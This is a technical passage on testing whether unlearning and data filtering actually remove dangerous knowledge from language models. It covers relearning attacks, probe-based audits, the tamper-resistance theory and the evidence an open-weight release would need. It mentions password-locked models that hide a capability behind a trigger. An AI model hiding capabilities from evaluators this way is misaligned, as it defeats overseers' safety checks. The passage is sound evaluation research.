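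| Method | Share of WMDP accuracy lost | Percentage points regained | Extra bits per token on general text |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 48% | 27 | 0 |
| Adaptive-RMU | 54% | 30 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent | 55% | about 1 at most | about 10 |

Gradient ascent reduced the model's accuracy to chance, so its original accuracy must have been about 56%. RMU and Adaptive-RMU also reduced it to near chance, but retraining restored almost all of the lost accuracy. Retraining restored very little after gradient ascent, but this is weak evidence that the method is more durable, because it had also ruined the model's ability to predict ordinary text. A score near chance can mean that the knowledge is gone, that the model still holds it in some form, or that the model no longer works.

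Log loss can be even more misleading here. After unlearning by a method called NPO, the model needed about 100 more bits to encode each token of text on the unwanted topics. Treating every token in its vocabulary as equally likely would take only about 17 bits per token. The model was now confidently wrong about the text, yet it lost only 29% of its accuracy on the questions. An evaluator relying on log loss would have rated it far worse than a model that knows nothing, even though it still answered well above chance.

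### Auditing what an unlearned model retains

Tests of a model's outputs can miss information that remains inside the model. Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning* with a deliberately superficial method. They retrained only the last layer of an image classifier so that it stopped naming one of its ten classes, and left the earlier layers unchanged. The method took about six seconds and beat five published unlearning methods on a standard test of whether a model's outputs reveal which images it trained on.

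Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, look at internal representations instead. They run the same text through the original model and the unlearned one, which gives two representations, $B$ and $U$. The label $Y$ records whether the text belongs to the forget set, the material that the model was supposed to lose. They then split the information that the two representations give about the label into four parts:

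$$I(Y;B,U) = \mathrm{Red} + \mathrm{Syn} + \mathrm{Unq}_B + \mathrm{Unq}_U.$$

Unique information ($\mathrm{Unq}$) is available from only one of the representations, redundant information ($\mathrm{Red}$) is available from either, and synergistic information ($\mathrm{Syn}$) is available only from both together. Suppose the label $Y$ takes two values with equal probability, so it carries 1 bit. If $B$ and $U$ each contain a copy of the label, the bit is redundant. If only $B$ does, the bit is unique to $B$. If $B$ and $U$ are two independent fair coin tosses and $Y$ records whether they differ, the bit is synergistic, because neither toss alone gives any information about $Y$.

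Goel and colleagues call the information unique to the original model "unlearned knowledge" and the redundant information "residual knowledge". Two further equations connect the parts to each model separately:

$$I(Y;B) = \mathrm{Red} + \mathrm{Unq}_B, \qquad I(Y;U) = \mathrm{Red} + \mathrm{Unq}_U.$$

That makes three equations for four unknown parts, so one part needs its own definition. Goel and colleagues define the redundant part using two linear probes, one for each model. Both probes predict the label, and training penalises them for disagreeing about any text. Residual knowledge is the entropy of the label minus the probes' average log loss. If the label's entropy is 1 bit and two agreeing probes have an average log loss of 0.6 bits, the residual knowledge is 0.4 bits. Because the probes are linear, this measure is closer to V-information than to mutual information.

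They tested five unlearning methods on TOFU, a benchmark about 200 invented authors, and on MUSE, which uses news articles and material from the Harry Potter books. These are the results in bits for an eight-billion-weight Llama model on TOFU, with the sum of the two parts added:

| Method | Unlearned knowledge | Residual knowledge | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
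| Gradient difference | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| RMU | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 |

The sum should be the same in every row because, by the equation for $I(Y;B)$, it is the information in the original model's representations, which unlearning cannot change. It varies by 0.26 bits, so at least one of the two columns contains sizeable errors. The order of the methods may still be right, but a difference as small as the one between SimNPO and RMU means little. The results on MUSE and TOFU are also surprisingly similar, given that the two benchmarks contain very different material. For all three models and all five methods, both quantities differ by at most 0.02 bits between them.

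The best evidence for the audit is that residual knowledge correlates with how easily unlearning can be reversed. Goel and colleagues report correlations of 0.60 to 0.71 with the success of restoring the forgotten material by fine-tuning, and 0.45 to 0.56 with the success of restoring it by editing the model's activations. A standard test based on the model's outputs gave lower correlations in every case. A correlation of 0.71 accounts for about half of the variation in success, which is useful for choosing models to examine more closely but not enough to show that any of them lacks the dangerous knowledge.

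A low measurement of residual knowledge can't show that a model lacks dangerous knowledge. RMU left the least residual knowledge in all of these audits, yet on WMDP it was one of the methods whose effects were almost completely reversed by retraining. The two studies used different material, so the results don't contradict each other. But an evaluator who approved RMU because of its low residual knowledge on TOFU would have badly misjudged how well its effects would last on WMDP.

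### Recognising a topic without knowing its content

The audit's label is also questionable, because a probe can predict whether a text belongs to the forget set without detecting any memory of it. A model that was never trained on a Harry Potter book could still represent a passage as being about young wizards, and a probe could use that to separate the passage from other texts.

Goel and colleagues partly address the concern that the topic alone gives the label away. They retrained models from scratch without the forget set and measured only 0.002 or 0.003 bits of residual knowledge on TOFU. If the topic were enough to predict the label, these models should have scored higher. But TOFU is the easier case, because the fictional authors to be forgotten and those to be kept are all the same kind of people. Goel and colleagues report no such control for MUSE, where the topic is a more obvious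 clue.

Unlearning can also make a text easier to recognise. If a method pushes the representations of forbidden texts into an unusual state, a probe can detect that state even if the model retains none of their content. This is enough for a filter that only has to recognise the topic. Goel and colleagues made unlearned models decline any question that both probes confidently assigned to the forget set, and the models then behaved more like models never trained on that set.

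In an audit for dangerous knowledge, the probe's label should be the correct answer to a question, not whether the question is on a list, and its test questions should cover facts that weren't in its training data. *Inside-Out* used a similar design for ordinary facts.

### Using a retrained model as the reference

Jeon and colleagues build the comparison with a retrained model into their measure, the Information Difference Index (IDI). They estimate how much information each layer of an image classifier has about whether an image belongs to the forgotten class. To do this, they freeze the network up to that layer and train the remaining layers afresh to detect the class. They then compare the original model $o$, the unlearned model $u$ and a model $r$ retrained without the class:

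$$\mathrm{IDI} = \frac{\sum_{\ell}\left[I(Z_\ell^{u};Y) - I(Z_\ell^{r};Y)\right]}{\sum_{\ell}\left[I(Z_\ell^{o};Y) - I(Z_\ell^{r};Y)\right]}.$$

Here $Z_\ell$ is the representation at layer $\ell$. An IDI of 1 means the unlearned model has as much of this information as the original, and 0 means it has as much as the retrained one. Suppose the information at two layers is 0.6 and 0.5 bits in the original, 0.3 and 0.2 in the retrained model, and 0.45 and 0.35 in the unlearned one. Summed over the two layers, the unlearned model has 0.3 bits more than the retrained one and the original has 0.6 bits more, so the IDI is $0.3/0.6 = 0.5$.

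Subtracting the retrained model's information matters because a model can be good at recognising things that were not in its training data. Jeon and colleagues attached a new final layer to each network and trained only that layer, on 2% of the data. The network originally trained without the forgotten class then reached 41% accuracy on that class, compared with 10% for guessing among ten classes. Networks from three of the unlearning methods scored above 82%. About 41 points of that accuracy evidently come from general knowledge of images, so an auditor who required zero information would fail even a model trained without the class.

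Several methods that did well on ordinary tests had a high IDI. SALUN made the network misclassify almost every image from the forgotten class, but its IDI was 0.94. SCRUB, another method, had an IDI of −0.06, slightly below the retrained model. On a larger set of images with five forgotten classes, SALUN had the lower IDI, at 0.34 compared with 0.52 for SCRUB. A method's good result on one task is therefore weak evidence about its effect on another.

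A score of zero isn't conclusive either, because differences from the retrained model can cancel across layers. If the unlearned model in the example had 0.2 bits at one layer and 0.3 at the other, it would be 0.1 below the retrained model at the first and 0.1 above it at the second, so its IDI would be 0.

The larger obstacle is the computation needed to retrain a reference model. Retraining took Jeon and colleagues about 44 hours for the larger set of images, and for a leading language model it would require repeating most of the original training. They allow another unlearned model to serve as the reference, but then a score of zero means only that the two models are equally informative, and both might retain the knowledge.

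### Models that never learned the material

Data filtering aims to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model so that it doesn't have to be removed later. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. For the strictest version, they removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version used a second program late in training to keep harmless documents that the list would have excluded. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

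The filtered models scored at about chance when they had to rate each answer separately, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of related scientific text. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after training, typically fail within a few hundred steps. Even retraining on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly disabled one of these safeguards, but it didn't change the filtered models' scores.

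The filtered models lacked the facts in their weights, but they could still represent and use them when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A test of stored knowledge is therefore weak evidence of what a model can do with a search engine. Adding one of the later safeguards reduced this problem, but no combination that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood retraining together with a supplied passage.

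Filters also make mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) calls the difficulty of labelling text accurately at scale a critical weakness, and discusses methods that confine unwanted knowledge to particular weights, which developers can then delete. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that unwanted passages often appear inside harmless documents, so removing whole documents also removes useful text. It adds that early language models sometimes acquired knowledge that seemed to be missing from their training data. Failing to find dangerous knowledge in the training data therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks it.

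### Why less information need not mean slower relearning

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with active suppression. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed the most medical fifth of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They then counted how many tokens of medical text each model needed in fine-tuning to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. The figures are in thousands of tokens:

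| Weights | Filtering documents | Filtering tokens | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130 | 160 | 170 | 390 |
| 521 million | 120 | 180 | 160 | 1,580 |
| 1,030 million | 100 | 230 | 150 | 2,090 |

For the largest model, suppression multiplied the necessary fine-tuning by about 20. With filtering alone, the model needed about a hundred thousand tokens of medical papers to catch up. That is about the length of a novel, too short to contain all the medicine in a fifth of the training text. The filtered model probably caught up mainly by learning the vocabulary and style of medical papers, which affect nearly every token. This may be part of the reason why these models seem so much easier to retrain than those of O'Brien and colleagues, who tested answers to factual questions. The amount of retraining needed depends heavily on what counts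 as recovery.

The suppressed model is the only filtered model whose original training used the removed documents, so its weights depend on them more than the others' do. Having less information about those documents therefore doesn't explain why it resists for longer. Suppression seems to have made the knowledge harder to learn, which is different from removing it.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues prove in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) that removing information content from a model does not guarantee any tamper resistance. In their simplest example, the input $X$ is equally likely to be −1 or 1, the correct label is $Y = X$, and the model computes $aX$ with a single weight, $a$.

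1. The developer releases the model with $a = 0$. Its output is always 0, so the output has no mutual information with the label, and no observer of the output can do better than guess.
2. Someone retrains the model using the squared loss, which is $\tfrac12(a-1)^2$ for every example.
3. The slope of this loss at $a = 0$ is −1, so one training step of size 1 changes $a$ to 1.
4. The model now gives the correct label every time.

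A model can score zero usable information at release and still recover completely after a single step of retraining, because the input already contains everything necessary. Therefore, no general rule can use a low score to set a minimum on the retraining needed for recovery.

Real networks give the same warning. Many different settings of a network's weights compute exactly the same function, so they have the same outputs and score the same on any test of behaviour, but some learn faster than others. Rosati and colleagues trained a small version of BERT on a task, then trained it to lose the relevant information. They measured V-information with a linear probe on the last layer and counted the updates needed to relearn the task:

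| Model | V-information (bits) | Updates to relearn |
|---|---|---|
| Taught the task | 0.66 | 0 |
| Taught the task, then made to lose it | 0.17 | 252 on average |
| Random weights | 0.20 | over 1,000 |

The random network had slightly more usable information than the second model but took at least four times as long to learn the task. In one run, Rosati and colleagues rewrote the second model's weights in an equivalent form. The number of updates it needed to learn the task fell from 280 to 25, while the V-information stayed the same.

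They also applied this idea to the models of O'Brien and colleagues. Depending on the form of the weights, the filtered model's disadvantage in relearning almost disappeared or reversed. They conclude that its apparent resistance is an artefact of how the weights are written. This conclusion is too strong, because they retrained on benchmark questions for fewer than 300 updates, while O'Brien and colleagues used scientific text and up to 10,000 steps. On questions left out of the retraining, the filtered model's best score was 54%, against 60% for the unfiltered model in its original form, though with so few runs this gap could be noise. The result is a good reason to repeat the longer tests with equivalent forms of the weights, but it doesn't show that filtering has no effect.

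### The asymmetry between presence and absence

One success is enough to show that information is accessible. If a single probe from a family $\mathcal{V}$ saves $b$ bits per label on new data, then, apart from sampling error, the V-information is at least $b$. If a single program $P$ reaches score $\delta$ on a task using a model with weights $\theta$, then the task's complexity given the model is at most the length of $P$:

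$$I_{\mathcal{V}} \geq b, \qquad C(T_\delta \mid \theta) \leq \mathrm{len}(P).$$

Even a successful probe doesn't necessarily show that the model has dangerous knowledge. A probe that predicts WMDP's answer key may be detecting which answers are longest, and one that predicts membership in the forget set may be detecting the topic.

To show that knowledge is absent, an evaluator must show that every probe in the family, or every program below a certain length, fails to extract it. This is sometimes possible. For example, when a linear probe is trained with log loss, every local minimum is a global one, so training can get arbitrarily close to the best linear probe for the sample. If that probe fails and there is enough data, linear probes can extract almost nothing. But this implies little about other kinds of probe. In the coin-toss example, a small neural network recovers the whole bit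 that a logistic probe misses.

Searching every possible program is infeasible. Someone could in principle try all of the roughly two million programs of up to 20 bits, but the short mathematics program for Olmo3-32B is 4,358 bits long, and there are more than $10^{1300}$ programs of up to that length.

However many probes fail to find dangerous knowledge in a model, a stronger one might still succeed. A representation could hold the knowledge in encrypted form, so that every feasible probe would fail while anyone with the key could read it. Nobody expects ordinary training to produce encryption, but password-locked models, which are trained to hide a capability unless the prompt contains a password, come close.

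An upper limit on mutual information would cover all observers, because none can extract more than the total. Xu and Strohmer (2025), in *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization*, use such a limit to give a guarantee that doesn't require a retrained model. While altering a model, they penalise the mutual information between what an auditor examines, such as the outputs, and a label recording whether the inputs came from the data to be kept or from a mixture that also includes the records to be forgotten. If the label is evenly split and the mutual information is 0.01 bits, even a perfect observer can guess the label correctly at most about 56% of the time.

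This proves that the influence of particular records is absent, but only from what the auditor examined. It doesn't prove that a skill is absent. As the one-weight model shows, outputs that carry no information don't protect against someone who can change the weights. Xu and Strohmer ran their tests on tabular data and images, and they report that a companion work applies the same principle to large language models.

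Absence is easiest to prove when the secret is random and the model never had access to it. If someone picks a random six-digit code after training ends, no analysis of the weights can give better than a one-in-a-million chance of guessing it. Data filtering aims for this ideal, but dangerous knowledge isn't random. Much of it follows from ordinary science, so a model may be able to work out some of what the filter removed, and documents supplied later can provide more.

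### Judging open-weight releases by task complexity

Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest that task complexity could help evaluators decide whether a model's weights are safe to publish. They define the information a model holds about an unsafe task as the number of bits by which access to the model shortens the shortest program for that task. If this number is low, they argue, publishing the weights doesn't make the task easier. The definition is attractive because it measures what the model adds rather than what it can do, so a task that anyone could already complete with a short program wouldn't count against the release.

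Nobody can get the evidence needed to establish a low value. To show that the difference is small, an evaluator needs an upper limit on the length of the shortest program without the model and a lower limit on its length with the model. Researchers can find upper limits by writing programs, but a lower limit would require proof that no shorter program exists.

Suppose the shortest known program for an unsafe task takes 1,000,000 bits without the model and 900,000 with it. Evaluators might judge the difference of 100,000 bits small enough to publish the weights. If someone later finds a prompt that does the task in 5,000 bits, the estimated difference rises to 995,000 bits, although the model hasn't changed. The first estimate was low because the evaluators hadn't found that prompt, so it didn't show that the model lacked the knowledge.

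The definition ignores the effort of finding the program. It also compares having the model with having no model, although a potential misuser can already download other models. For a release decision, it would make more sense to measure how much a new model shortens the best program when that program can also use everything already public.

### What a bound for a stated budget would need

An evaluator can't rule out every observer, but could try to show that nobody with certain resources will succeed. The claim would have the form "no one who spends at most this much computation, data and expert time will reach this score". To support it, the evaluator would need several things:

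1. **A score that matters.** The test has to be one that anyone able to do the dangerous task would pass, or a failure on it proves little. WMDP is only a proxy, and its multiple-choice format makes small changes in score hard to interpret.
2. **A complete budget.** It should cover the data, computation and expertise for retraining, as well as search tools, supplied documents and other models. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues would pass under a budget that excluded documents and might fail under one that included them.
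3. **A search stronger than the one it stands in for.** The evaluators should try several kinds of training with well-chosen settings, and equivalent forms of the weights. They should first show that their methods work on models known to hide an ability.
4. **Reference models.** A model that never learned the material shows how much a newcomer needs, and one that openly knows it shows what success looks like. Tests on general text are also necessary, so that nobody mistakes a broken model for a safe one.

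All this would still be a record of failed attempts, but we can use it to put an upper bound on how often similar attempts would succeed. If 20 independent teams try and none succeeds, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 14% of similar teams would succeed. Getting that figure below 1% takes about 300 teams, all of them unsuccessful. The calculation assumes that the teams are a random sample of the people who might misuse the model, but real misusers may be more persistent or know something that the evaluators don't.

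A mathematical guarantee would have to limit how much progress any permitted retraining method can make at each step, not just describe the model at the start. Rosati and colleagues point out that it would also have to hold for whichever equivalent form of the weights learns fastest, among those an attacker could reach with little effort. They offer no such guarantee for a language model. Their theorem about training speed gives the maximum number of steps that recovery could need under certain conditions, but a safety guarantee requires the minimum.

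Evaluators also need to specify the date to which the budget applies, because computation gets cheaper and methods improve. A small group that can't afford a given amount of retraining today may be able to in three years. For published weights, the evaluators would have to choose a budget large enough to cover the whole period in which people might still use the model.
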